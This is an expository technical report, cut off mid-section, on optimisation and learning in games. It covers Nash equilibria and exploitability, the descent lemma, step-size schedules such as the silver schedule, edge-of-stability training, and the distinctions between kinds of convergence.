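# Optimisation and learning in games: step-wise guarantees, limit guarantees and the choice of solution concept

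## One objective or several learners: the two problems compared

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the input that gives a function its smallest value. Engineers use it to size beams, and machine-learning researchers use it to train neural networks, where the function measures the network's errors and the inputs are its adjustable numbers. Large problems rarely have a formula for the answer, so an algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it.

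Game theory deals with several decision-makers who each have their own aims and whose results depend on what the others choose. The study of learning in games combines game theory with optimisation. Every player keeps adjusting its choices to improve its own result, as trading programs do in a market, or two copies of a program when they learn a board game by playing each other.

When we minimise a single function, we can usually prove that each step reduces it, and work out from this where the process ends up. What can we prove when there are several objectives and each step is chosen to improve only one of them?

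### Minimising one function

A minimisation problem consists of a set of allowed points and a function $f$, the objective, which assigns a number to each point. The task is to find a point $x$ where $f(x)$ is as small as possible. (Maximising $f$ is the same as minimising $-f$, so one theory covers both.)

If $f$ is smooth, it has a gradient at every point, written $\nabla f(x)$. This is the list of the function's slopes at $x$, one for each coordinate. It points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, so the opposite direction is the steepest way down. Gradient descent takes a short step that way and repeats:

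$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \, \nabla f(x_t)$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, and each application of the formula is one iteration. For $f(x) = x^2$, whose gradient is $2x$, starting at $x = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $x = 0.8$, 0.64 and 0.512 after the first three steps, while the objective falls from 1 to 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26. With $\eta = 1$, $x$ alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so convergence depends on the step size.

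The function $x^2$ and its minimum stay the same as the algorithm runs, so a single evaluation at the current point shows how much progress the algorithm has made.

### Games and their equilibria

The simplest model of several decision-makers is the normal-form game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a numerical payoff to every combination of the players' actions. All players choose at the same time, and each wants its own payoff to be large.

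Matching Pennies is a standard, very small example. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal it. If the pennies match, player 1 keeps both; otherwise, player 2 does. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player need not commit to one action. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, from which the player draws at random and independently of the others; a pure strategy puts all the probability on a single action. Payoffs then become expected payoffs. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 shows heads and $q$ the probability that player 2 does. Adding up the four cells, each weighted by its probability, gives player 1 an expected payoff of

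$$u_1(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

and player 2 gets exactly the negative of this. One way to read a mixed strategy, which Ratliff (2021) offers in *An Introduction to Learning in Games*, is as a policy for many rounds of the same game, where the player cares about the average result.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability $q$. Player 1 then earns $2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails, so the unique best response is always heads if $q$ is above one half and always tails if $q$ is below one half. At exactly one half, both actions and every mixture of them earn zero.

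A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. He also showed that a mixed strategy can belong to an equilibrium only if every action it uses is a best response to the others' strategies, which makes equilibria easy to check by hand. A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between them.

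In Matching Pennies, no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. At heads–heads player 2 would switch to tails, at heads–tails player 1 would switch to tails, at tails–tails player 2 would switch to heads, and at tails–heads player 1 would switch to heads. For mixed strategies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. If $q$ were above one half, player 1's only best response would be to always play heads. Player 2's only best response to that is to always play tails, so $q$ would be zero, a contradiction. Similar arguments rule out $q$ below one half and any $p$ other than one half. The game therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players play heads with probability one half and each has an expected payoff of zero.

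At this equilibrium $q = 1/2$, so player 1 is indifferent between all its mixtures and has no reason of its own to play $p = 1/2$, which will matter for learning. The equilibrium still requires $p = 1/2$ because player 2 would start to exploit any other value.

Exploitability turns that remark into a measure. For each player, take the difference between what it would earn by best-responding to the current strategies and what it earns now, then add the differences up. The total is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In Matching Pennies player 1's best response earns $|2q-1|$ and player 2's earns $|2p-1|$, while their current payoffs cancel, so exploitability comes to

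$$|2p-1| + |2q-1|$$

This is 0 at the equilibrium, 0.2 at $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.5$, and 2 at any pair of pure strategies. Some authors score each player's strategy separately, so a pure strategy in this game scores 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives this figure and calls the summed version "NashConv".

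Exploitability measures how much players could gain by changing strategy, and only indirectly how far their strategies are from an equilibrium. If no player can gain more than some small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone, the strategies form an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues warn that such strategies may be far from any exact equilibrium, even in a game that has only one.

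### Three kinds of game

How the players' payoffs relate to one another decides much of what a learner can hope for, and three cases recur.

In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. In Ratliff's example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and both get 1 if they pick the same side of the road and 0 if they do not. Common-interest games are the closest that games with several players come to ordinary optimisation, since there is only one function to improve, but each player controls only part of its input. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both choose the first of two actions, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing the second action is then a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing, even though both would earn three times as much if they switched together.

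In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one wins exactly what the other loses, as in Matching Pennies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out a theory of the two-player case, and Nash later presented the equilibrium point as a generalisation of their solution.

General-sum games place no restriction on the players' payoffs. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which shows that an equilibrium need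 not be good for anybody.

With a single player, these distinctions disappear. There is nobody else to respond to, so a Nash equilibrium is an optimum of that player's payoff.

### Everyone learning at once

A Nash equilibrium is a condition on a set of strategies, and its definition does not explain how players would find one. Farina (2024), in *Perspectives on learning in games*, describes this gap as one between learning, which is dynamic and concerns one player at a time, and equilibrium, which is static and concerns all players together.

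A learning rule is a fixed procedure by which a player changes its strategy from one round to the next, given what it observes. In the usual model, as *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) describes it, every player chooses an action in each round, receives some feedback and updates its strategy. In some versions, a player learns what each of its actions would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. For player 1 in Matching Pennies, these are the two numbers $2q-1$ and $1-2q$. In others, a player learns only the payoff of the action it took.

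Gradient steps make a natural learning rule. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, study two players with two actions each, where each player repeatedly moves its own probability a little way up the slope of its own expected payoff. For Matching Pennies their formulas become

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(4q_t - 2), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t - \eta\,(4p_t - 2)$$

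with one extra provision: a player whose step would take its probability below 0 or above 1 stops at the boundary.

Each half of this looks like the gradient method for a single function (uphill this time, since payoffs are to be maximised). But player 1's slope contains $q$, and player 2's contains $p$. Ratliff writes player $i$'s task as minimising a cost $f_i(x_i, x_{-i})$, where player $i$ chooses $x_i$ and the other players choose $x_{-i}$.

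If the other players keep their strategies fixed, a player faces an ordinary optimisation problem. With player 2 fixed at $q = 0.6$, for example, player 1 does best by showing heads every time. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this reduction to a one-player problem is exact when the other players are fixed and fails when they are learning too. If both players start at 0.6 with a step size of 0.05, player 1 initially earns 0.04, and its first step takes $p$ to 0.62. That step would have raised its payoff to 0.048 if player 2 had stayed at $q = 0.6$. But player 2 moves to $q = 0.58$ at the same time, so player 1 earns 0.0384, less than before the step.

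Player 1's payoff has only dipped here, and small dips might be tolerable if its best response stayed the same. In Matching Pennies, however, player 1's best response switches from always heads to always tails as soon as $q$ falls below one half, and everything it has learnt so far then favours the wrong action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the size of the advantage from defecting changes as the other player learns, but defecting remains the best response throughout, so each player can treat the other as a fixed part of the environment and still get the right answer. The problem arises in games where the best response depends on what the other players are doing.

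Nash's proof that equilibria exist contains a learning rule. For each action that would have earned more than a player's current mixture, the rule adds the difference to that action's weight, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Nash showed that the combinations of strategies this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is at least one, because the rule is a continuous map from the set of strategy combinations to itself. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that repeating the rule leads to an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who start at $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.5$ and apply the rule move to $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.417$ and then to $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.357$, a little further from the equilibrium each time.

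### Words for the same thing

People who come to this subject from economics, machine learning and control theory use different terms. Albrecht and colleagues write "policy" and "reward" where a game theorist writes "strategy" and "payoff". Ratliff mostly has players minimise costs rather than maximise payoffs, which only reverses the signs.

The names for guarantees also vary, and the differences can mislead. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (Zhou, Dong and Wang, 2025) uses "pointwise convergence" for the case where the strategies themselves settle on a single point, and distinguishes it from merely approaching the set of equilibria. Results about the current strategies, rather than their average over time, are usually called "last-iterate convergence". *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis)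 uses this term and measures progress by a "gap function", a quantity of the same kind as exploitability. From here on, this report uses the terms strategy, payoff, exploitability and pointwise convergence, even where a source uses others.

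## Step-wise guarantees: how each update is shown to improve the objective

The standard proof that gradient descent works on a single function has two parts. The first shows that every update improves a specified quantity by at least a specified amount, which is a step-wise guarantee. The second adds up those amounts to prove a limit guarantee, which describes where the process ends up after infinitely many updates.

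### The descent lemma

A gradient gives the slope at one point, and the slope changes as soon as the algorithm moves. How far the algorithm can safely move depends on how fast the slope can change. A function is $L$-smooth if

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. For a function of one variable with a second derivative, this means that the second derivative, which measures curvature, always lies between $-L$ and $L$.

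Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, derives the key inequality by adding up the slopes along a step. Suppose the algorithm moves from $x$ to $x+d$. After a fraction $u$ of the way it has travelled $u\|d\|$, so the gradient has changed by at most $Lu\|d\|$, and the slope in the direction of $d$ exceeds its starting value $\nabla f(x)\cdot d$ by at most $Lu\|d\|^2$. Integrating over $u$ from 0 to 1 gives the descent lemma:

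$$f(x+d) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot d + \tfrac{L}{2}\|d\|^2$$

Gradient descent moves by $d = -\eta\nabla f(x_t)$. Substituting this gives

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \eta\left(1 - \tfrac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2$$

If the gradient stayed constant along the step, $f$ would fall by $\eta\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2$. Because the gradient changes, the actual fall can be smaller, by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2$. The first quantity grows in proportion to $\eta$ and the second in proportion to $\eta^2$, so they are equal at $\eta = 2/L$. Any smaller positive step size lowers $f$, unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at $\eta = 1/L$, where it equals $\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2/(2L)$.

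Take $f(x) = 2x^2$, starting from $x = 1$. The gradient is $4x$, so $L = 4$ and the threshold $2/L$ is 0.5. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-4\eta$.

| Step size $\eta$ | Factor applied to $x$ | Values of $f$ at the start and after one and two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2, 0.72, 0.2592 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 2, 0.72, 0.2592 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 2, 3.92, 7.6832 |

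With $\eta = 0.1$, the lemma guarantees that the first step lowers $f$ by at least $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 16 = 1.28$, and $f$ falls by exactly that amount, from 2 to 0.72. The bound holds with equality because the curvature of $2x^2$ equals $L$ everywhere, so no better bound is possible without assuming more about $f$. With $\eta = 0.4$, the algorithm jumps over the minimum at every step but makes the same progress as with 0.1. With $\eta = 0.6$, it lands further from the minimum each time and diverges.

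### From one step to the limit

Set $\eta = 1/L$ and rearrange the inequality so that the squared gradient stands alone on the left:

$$\tfrac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \le f(x_t) - f(x_{t+1})$$

Now add up the first $T$ steps. On the right-hand side, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last survive:

$$\tfrac{1}{2L}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; f(x_0) - f(x_T) \;\le\; f(x_0) - f_{\min}$$

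The first of these two inequalities is still only the step-wise fact, repeated $T$ times. The second is where it becomes a limit fact, because it uses something that no single step can supply: $f$ has a lowest value $f_{\min}$. The total on the left therefore stays below a fixed number however large $T$ grows. The smallest of $T$ terms is at most their average, so

$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2L\,(f(x_0) - f_{\min})}{T}$$

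and the gradient itself must tend to zero, since an infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms vanish. Without the floor there is no limit to speak of. On $f(x) = -x$ every step lowers the value by exactly $\eta$, forever.

A gradient that tends to zero does not guarantee that the method approaches a minimum. Points where the gradient is zero, called stationary points, include local maxima and saddle points, from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others. The points $x_t$ also need not converge. For example, on $f(x) = \log(1+e^{-x})$ the value falls at every step and the gradient tends to zero while $x_t$ grows without bound.

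The bound guarantees a gradient of length below $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness* (2023) notes that this order is the best possible for non-convex functions. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, use a related measure, the number of gradient evaluations needed to find a point that no small move can improve by more than $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $L/\varepsilon$ evaluations when one player minimises a bounded function, but finding the corresponding point for a minimiser facing a maximiser can take exponentially many.

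Under further assumptions, the same decrease per step gives a stronger limit guarantee. One such assumption is convexity, which means that the function's graph never lies below any of its tangents. The last row of the table uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the value is far above the minimum. Some non-convex functions also satisfy this condition.

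| Assumption about an $L$-smooth $f$ | Guarantee after $T$ steps of size $1/L$ |
|---|---|
| $f$ has a lowest value | smallest squared gradient length $\le 2L(f(x_0)-f_{\min})/T$ |
| $f$ is also convex, with a minimum at $x^*$ | $f(x_T)-f_{\min} \le L\lVert x_0-x^*\rVert^2/(2T)$ |
| $\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu(f(x)-f_{\min})$ for some $\mu>0$ | $f(x_T)-f_{\min} \le (1-\mu/L)^T(f(x_0)-f_{\min})$ |

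For the last row, put the condition into the descent inequality: each step then removes at least the fraction $\mu/L$ of whatever gap remains.

### Lyapunov functions

The argument requires a quantity that decreases at every step and is bounded below, but this quantity need not be the objective. A Lyapunov function is a function of the current state that decreases along every trajectory until the process reaches a target set. For gradient descent with $\eta < 2/L$, $f$ itself is a Lyapunov function, and the target set is the set of stationary points.

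Convex functions have a second. Weissmann's proof of the middle row of the table shows that, with $\eta = 1/L$,

$$f(x_{t+1}) - f_{\min} \le \tfrac{L}{2}\left(\|x_t-x^*\|^2 - \|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2\right)$$

The left side is never negative, so the distance to a minimiser never grows. Adding up the steps again gives the $1/T$ rate.

It is often convenient to combine the two. *A systematic approach to Lyapunov analyses of continuous-time models in convex optimization* (2022) treats gradient flow, the smooth path $X_t$ that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink to nothing, with the function

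$$V(t) = t\,(f(X_t)-f_{\min}) + \tfrac12\|X_t-x^*\|^2$$

Along the flow the velocity of $X_t$ is $-\nabla f(X_t)$, so $V$ changes at the rate

$$f(X_t)-f_{\min} \;-\; \nabla f(X_t)\cdot(X_t-x^*) \;-\; t\,\|\nabla f(X_t)\|^2$$

Because $f$ is convex, $f(X_t)-f_{\min}$ is at most $\langle\nabla f(X_t),\,X_t-x^*\rangle$, so $V$ never increases. Since $V$ starts at $\tfrac12\|X_0-x^*\|^2$, $f(X_t)-f_{\min}$ is at most $\|X_0-x^*\|^2/(2t)$.

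*Acceleration Methods* (d'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor, 2021) explains that the method is attractive because it reduces the analysis of $N$ iterations to the analysis of one. D'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor call the functions used in this method potential functions, a term that means something else in game theory.

Step-wise guarantees do not require gradients either. In single-agent reinforcement learning, a learner picks an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a next state, whose probabilities are determined by the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of future rewards from state $s$, where a reward $k$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Policy improvement replaces the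 action in every state with one that has the highest $Q^\pi$.

The new policy $\pi'$ is at least as good as the old policy $\pi$ in every state. By construction, following $\pi'$ for one round and then returning to $\pi$ is worth at least as much as following $\pi$ throughout. This holds in every state, including the next one, so following $\pi'$ for two rounds before returning is worth at least as much as following it for one, and so on. As the number of rounds grows, the part of the total that depends on $\pi$ shrinks to zero, leaving $V^{\pi'}(s)$.

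Suppose state A offers two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1 each round, and moving gives no reward but leads to state B, which gives a reward of 2 in every round from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy of staying has value 10 in A, and B has value 20. Moving has value $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so policy improvement switches the action, which raises the value of A from 10 to 18 and leaves the value of B unchanged.

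The negative of the sum of all state values is a Lyapunov function here. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies, and a policy never returns once a better one has replaced it, so the process stops. It stops only when no single change of action helps in any state, which means the policy is optimal. The proof requires the rewards and transition probabilities to stay fixed across the update, but a second learner in the environment can change them.

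### Steps that raise the objective

A limit guarantee does not require descent at every step. For gradient descent with step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity, Weissmann proves that the gradient tends to zero unless the value falls without bound. Early steps longer than $2/L$ can still raise the value. On $2x^2$, where $L=4$, the step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 starting from $x=1$ take the value from 2 to 18, 18, 2 and 0. The last step lands exactly on the minimum because its size happens to equal $1/L$. With shrinking step sizes, descent returns for good once the steps are short enough.

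Guarantees are harder to prove when long steps recur. Young showed in 1953 that varying the step size speeds up gradient descent on quadratic functions, but his step sizes can make it diverge on other convex functions. For decades, nobody could prove that any schedule beat the textbook rate on those other functions.

Grimmer (2023), in *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, analysed whole patterns of steps at once. One pattern alternates steps of $2.9/L$ and $1.5/L$. On $2x^2$, where $L = 4$, it raises the value from 2 to 7.22 and then lowers it to 1.805. A single step of $1/L$ reaches the minimum of this function, but the pattern can make faster progress on flatter ones. For example, $0.02x^2$ also meets the smoothness condition with $L = 4$, and there two steps of $1/L$ shrink $x$ by 2%, while Grimmer's pair shrinks it by 4.4%.

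Grimmer's proofs guarantee that the objective falls over each complete pattern of steps, but do not constrain its values in between. Short patterns do not improve the worst-case guarantee. For the alternating pattern, he proves an error bound of about $LD^2/(2.2T)$ after $T$ steps, where $D$ bounds the distance to the minimiser, which is weaker than the $LD^2/(4T+2)$ already known for constant steps of $1/L$. But a pattern of 127 steps, the longest of them $370/L$, improves the guarantee to $LD^2/(5.83T)$. A computer found the certificates for these bounds in exact arithmetic. Grimmer also ran the patterns on randomly generated least-squares problems with 4,000 variables. With the seven-step pattern, the objective oscillated rapidly within each pattern but converged overall.

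All of these bounds shrink like $1/T$, but two papers improved the exponent in September 2023. Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, reached a rate of about $1/T^{1.02}$, which they later improved to $1/T^{1.06}$. Altschuler and Parrilo obtained a faster rate with their silver schedule.

The argument in *Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) is easiest to follow with two steps. For functions whose curvature lies between 1 and 4, the best constant step size for gradient descent is 0.4, which in the worst case multiplies the distance to the minimiser by 0.6 at each step, and so by 0.36 over two. Alternating between step sizes of 1/3 and 1/2 lowers the two-step factor to 1/3. On a quadratic with curvature 4, the step of 1/2 leaves the distance unchanged, because it equals the $2/L$ threshold, but the step of 1/3 cuts it to a third. On a quadratic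 with curvature 1, the two steps multiply the distance by 2/3 and 1/2. For both steps to make poor progress, a function would need high curvature at the long step and low curvature at the short one, and a convex function cannot change its curvature so freely.

*Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2023) extends the idea to any number of steps. Step sizes are in units of $1/L$, and $\rho = 1+\sqrt2$ is the silver ratio. The schedule starts with the single step $\sqrt2$. Each later stage puts a longer step between two copies of the schedule so far, and the $k$-th such step has size $1+\rho^{k-1}$. The first seven steps are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2 and 1.41. (The papers print the fourth as $1+\sqrt2$, but their formula gives $2+\sqrt2$.) Every second step is at or above the threshold of 2. Each new peak is larger than the last by a factor that approaches 2.41, and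 peaks of each larger size occur half as often.

For $n = 2^k-1$ steps they prove

$$f(x_n) - f_{\min} \le \frac{L\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{2\,n^{1.2716}}$$

where the exponent is $\log_2\rho$. Constant steps of $1/L$ guarantee $L\|x_0-x^*\|^2/(4n)$. The silver bound is about 3.3 times smaller after 1,023 steps and about 22 times smaller after a million.

The descent lemma is no help in proving this, since it gives no fall at all for half of the steps. Altschuler and Parrilo use instead an inequality that holds between any two points of an $L$-smooth convex function, however far apart:

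$$f(x_i) \ge f(x_j) + \nabla f(x_j)\cdot(x_i-x_j) + \tfrac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x_i)-\nabla f(x_j)\|^2$$

The proof applies the inequality to pairs of points drawn from the whole trajectory and the minimiser, then adds the results with non-negative weights chosen so that the sum simplifies to the bound. The weights for a long schedule are built from two copies of the weights for the schedule half as long, plus a few corrections, so the proof covers schedules of any length.

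The silver schedule does not guarantee descent at every step, and its bound holds only at particular stopping times, so it does not cover a run that ends just after a peak in the objective. Zhang, Lee, Du and Chen arranged blocks of the schedule so that a guarantee holds at every stopping time. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that their exponent is about 1.12, lower than the silver schedule's 1.27.

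No schedule of step sizes fixed in advance can do much better than the silver schedule. *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, November 2026) proves that for every such schedule of $n$ steps, even with negative steps, there is a smooth convex function on which the error is at least a constant times $L\|x_0-x^*\|^2/n^{1.2716}$. This settles a conjecture of Altschuler and Parrilo. Going faster requires changing the update itself. Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983 adds momentum, a memory of earlier steps, and reaches a rate of $1/n^2$. Like the silver schedule, it does not lower the objective at every step, but its proofs rest on a Lyapunov function that combines the objective with other terms.

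If the objective is bounded below, descent at every step is sufficient for its values to converge, but it is not necessary. Whenever the objective converges to its minimum, the largest value it will reach from the current step onward never increases, so in a trivial sense some quantity always descends. But computing that quantity requires knowing the rest of the run, so it cannot be used to show that the run will converge. The proofs by Grimmer and by Altschuler and Parrilo succeed because they establish a bound over many steps without that knowledge.

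### Training at the edge of stability

The convex results assume a single $L$ that holds everywhere. The training loss of a neural network is not convex, and its curvature changes during training. Researchers therefore track the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction at the current point. If the sharpness were constant, a step size $\eta$ would be stable only if the sharpness were below $2/\eta$.

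In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a constant step size and measured the sharpness. It rose until it crossed $2/\eta$, which is 200 for the step size of 0.01 in one of their runs. Gradient descent then became unstable, as the quadratic example would suggest, but it did not diverge, and the sharpness hovered near $2/\eta$. When they cut the step size in the middle of a run, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new, higher threshold. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the loss in this regime as oscillating yet converging in the long run.

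The instability can limit itself, as in the toy function $f(x,y) = \tfrac12 y x^2$ with $y$ positive. The curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$, and the slope in the $y$ direction is $\tfrac12x^2$. If $y$ exceeds $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step, as in the example with $\eta = 0.6$. But as $x$ grows, the slope in $y$ gets steeper, so gradient descent lowers $y$ faster. Once $y$ drops below $2/\eta$, $x$ shrinks again. In a real network, other parts of the loss push the sharpness back up, so it hovers around $2/\eta$.

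Work from 2025 proposed that gradient descent follows, on average, a smooth path called the central flow, which is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is below $2/\eta$. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes that derivation as heuristic and obtains the central flow as the limit of gradient descent when the loss is shaped like an increasingly sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillations. On a convolutional network, both flows matched the training loss of actual gradient descent, but only Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot in sharpness at the start of the unstable phase. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports edge-of-stability behaviour in several families of optimisers, though they vary considerably in how close they come to the predicted threshold.

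The central flow recovers part of the descent guarantee that the individual steps lose. Confinement removes only the part of the downhill direction that would carry the network past the threshold, and what remains still points downhill or is zero. The training loss therefore never rises along the smoothed path, even though the loss that the algorithm records oscillates around the smoothed values. This makes the training loss a Lyapunov function for the flow. The evidence that the flow approximates the network's actual training well comes from the derivation in the limiting case and from experiments.

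## Limit guarantees: what it can mean to converge

The proofs in the previous section use the fact that a quantity that keeps falling and is bounded below must converge. This does not guarantee that the points $x_t$ converge, since they may also move along the floor of a valley without settling, or diverge to infinity.

The word "convergence" has several meanings. In the table below, the target is the set of points we hope to reach, such as the stationary points of an objective $f$ or the Nash equilibria of a game. A trajectory is the path of states from one starting point.

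| Kind of convergence | What it means |
|---|---|
| Of the value | $f(x_t)$ tends to a limit |
| Of a subsequence | at some infinite selection of times, $x_t$ tends to a point of the target |
| To a set (set-wise) | the distance from $x_t$ to the target tends to zero |
| To a point (pointwise) | $x_t$ tends to one point of the target |
| Uniform | every trajectory converges to a point of the target, and one continuous function $L$ falls along all of them until they reach it |

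The table lists the kinds of convergence from weakest to strongest. If $f$ is continuous and never increases along the process, and the target is closed and bounded, each kind implies all those above it.

None of them implies the one below it. The earlier example of $\log(1+e^{-x})$ shows this for the first two, since the value converges but the trajectory has no limit point.

A walk round a circle illustrates the next two gaps. The walker goes round a circle of radius 1 in steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the target is one marked point. The steps add up to infinity, so the walker never stops going round. The steps also shrink, so a walker who passes the mark on step $t$ lands within $1/t$ of it. The positions after these steps converge to the mark, but the full walk does not, because every lap also visits the far side. If the target is instead the whole circle, the walk converges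 to the target set but does not converge to any single point in it.

When gradient descent runs with a constant step size below $2/L$ on an $L$-smooth function that is bounded below, the descent lemma implies that the gradient tends to zero along the iterates. If the iterates stay bounded, the whole sequence, not just a subsequence, approaches the set of stationary points.

Norton (1995), in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, gives a pair of examples that separates pointwise from uniform convergence. Both are rules for moving a point round a circle, where $\theta$ is the angle measured anticlockwise from the rightmost point and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1/2:

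$$\theta \mapsto \theta + \alpha\cos\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \mapsto \theta + \alpha\cos^2\theta$$

Under both rules only the top and bottom of the circle stay fixed, and every trajectory converges to one of them. With $\cos\theta$, all other points climb to the top from both sides, and $L = (1-\sin\theta)/2$ decreases along the way. With $\cos^2\theta$, points on the right climb to the top, but points on the left slide down to the bottom. No continuous function can decrease along all of these trajectories, because the right side would require it to be lower at the top than at the bottom, and the left side would require the reverse.

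This matters when something disturbs the process. Under the $\cos^2\theta$ rule with $\alpha = 0.4$, a point at the top nudged 0.01 anticlockwise takes about 250 steps to get halfway down the left side, then continues to the bottom. Another anticlockwise nudge there sends it up the right side. Under the $\cos\theta$ rule, a point nudged away from the top returns to it.

Despite the word "uniform", the definition does not require a common time limit for all starting points. Even with $\cos\theta$, a point that starts close enough to the bottom can take arbitrarily long to get away.

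### A descent that never settles

Descent does not guarantee pointwise convergence, even in ordinary minimisation. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give an explicit example, a "Mexican hat" function. At distance $r<1$ from the centre and angle $\theta$, its value is

$$f(r,\theta) = e^{-\frac{1}{1-r^2}}\left[1 - \frac{4r^4}{4r^4+(1-r^2)^4}\,\sin\!\left(\theta-\frac{1}{1-r^2}\right)\right]$$

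The function $f$ has its minimum value, zero, on and outside the unit circle. The exponential factor makes a dome that flattens out towards the circle, and the sine term cuts a groove that winds round the dome infinitely often.

Gradient flow that starts on the curve $\theta = 1/(1-r^2)$ stays on it. The sine is zero on this curve, so the value there is $e^{-\theta}$. Each lap divides the value by $e^{2\pi}$, about 535, and brings the trajectory closer to the unit circle. Each lap also takes about 535 times as long as the one before, because the flow slows as the gradient shrinks.

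Absil and colleagues also choose separate points along the curve, at equal angles. With steps of one radian, the $k$-th point lies at radius $\sqrt{1-1/k}$ and has value $e^{-k}$, so the value falls by 63% at every step. From some step on, each fall is also at least 0.158 times the gradient's length times the step's length. Many line-search methods, which choose each step length by testing the objective, guarantee a fall of this kind. The value converges to the minimum and the points converge to the unit circle as a set, but they have no single limit, because the angles 1, 2, 3 and so on come arbitrarily close to every direction.

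The idea is much older than the formula. In 1944 Curry described a surface with a spiral gully that winds round a circle infinitely many times, and pointed out that steepest descent would follow the gully.

Theorems about gradient flow therefore usually guarantee convergence to a set. Mertikopoulos (2020), in *Games, Dynamics & Optimization*, assumes that $f$ is $L$-smooth and that, for every level $c < \sup f$, the region where $f$ lies below $c$ is bounded. Then the trajectory converges to the set of critical (stationary) points, but not necessarily to any one of them. The hat function meets both conditions if we add a smooth wall that rises outwards from the unit circle, and this leaves the spiral inside unchanged.

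The theorem carries over to algorithms whose step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, even if their gradients are noisy, because such algorithms follow the flow more and more closely over any fixed stretch of time. Mertikopoulos reports that, under somewhat stronger conditions, they converge with probability 1 to a connected piece of the critical set on which $f$ is constant.

### Why analytic functions are safe

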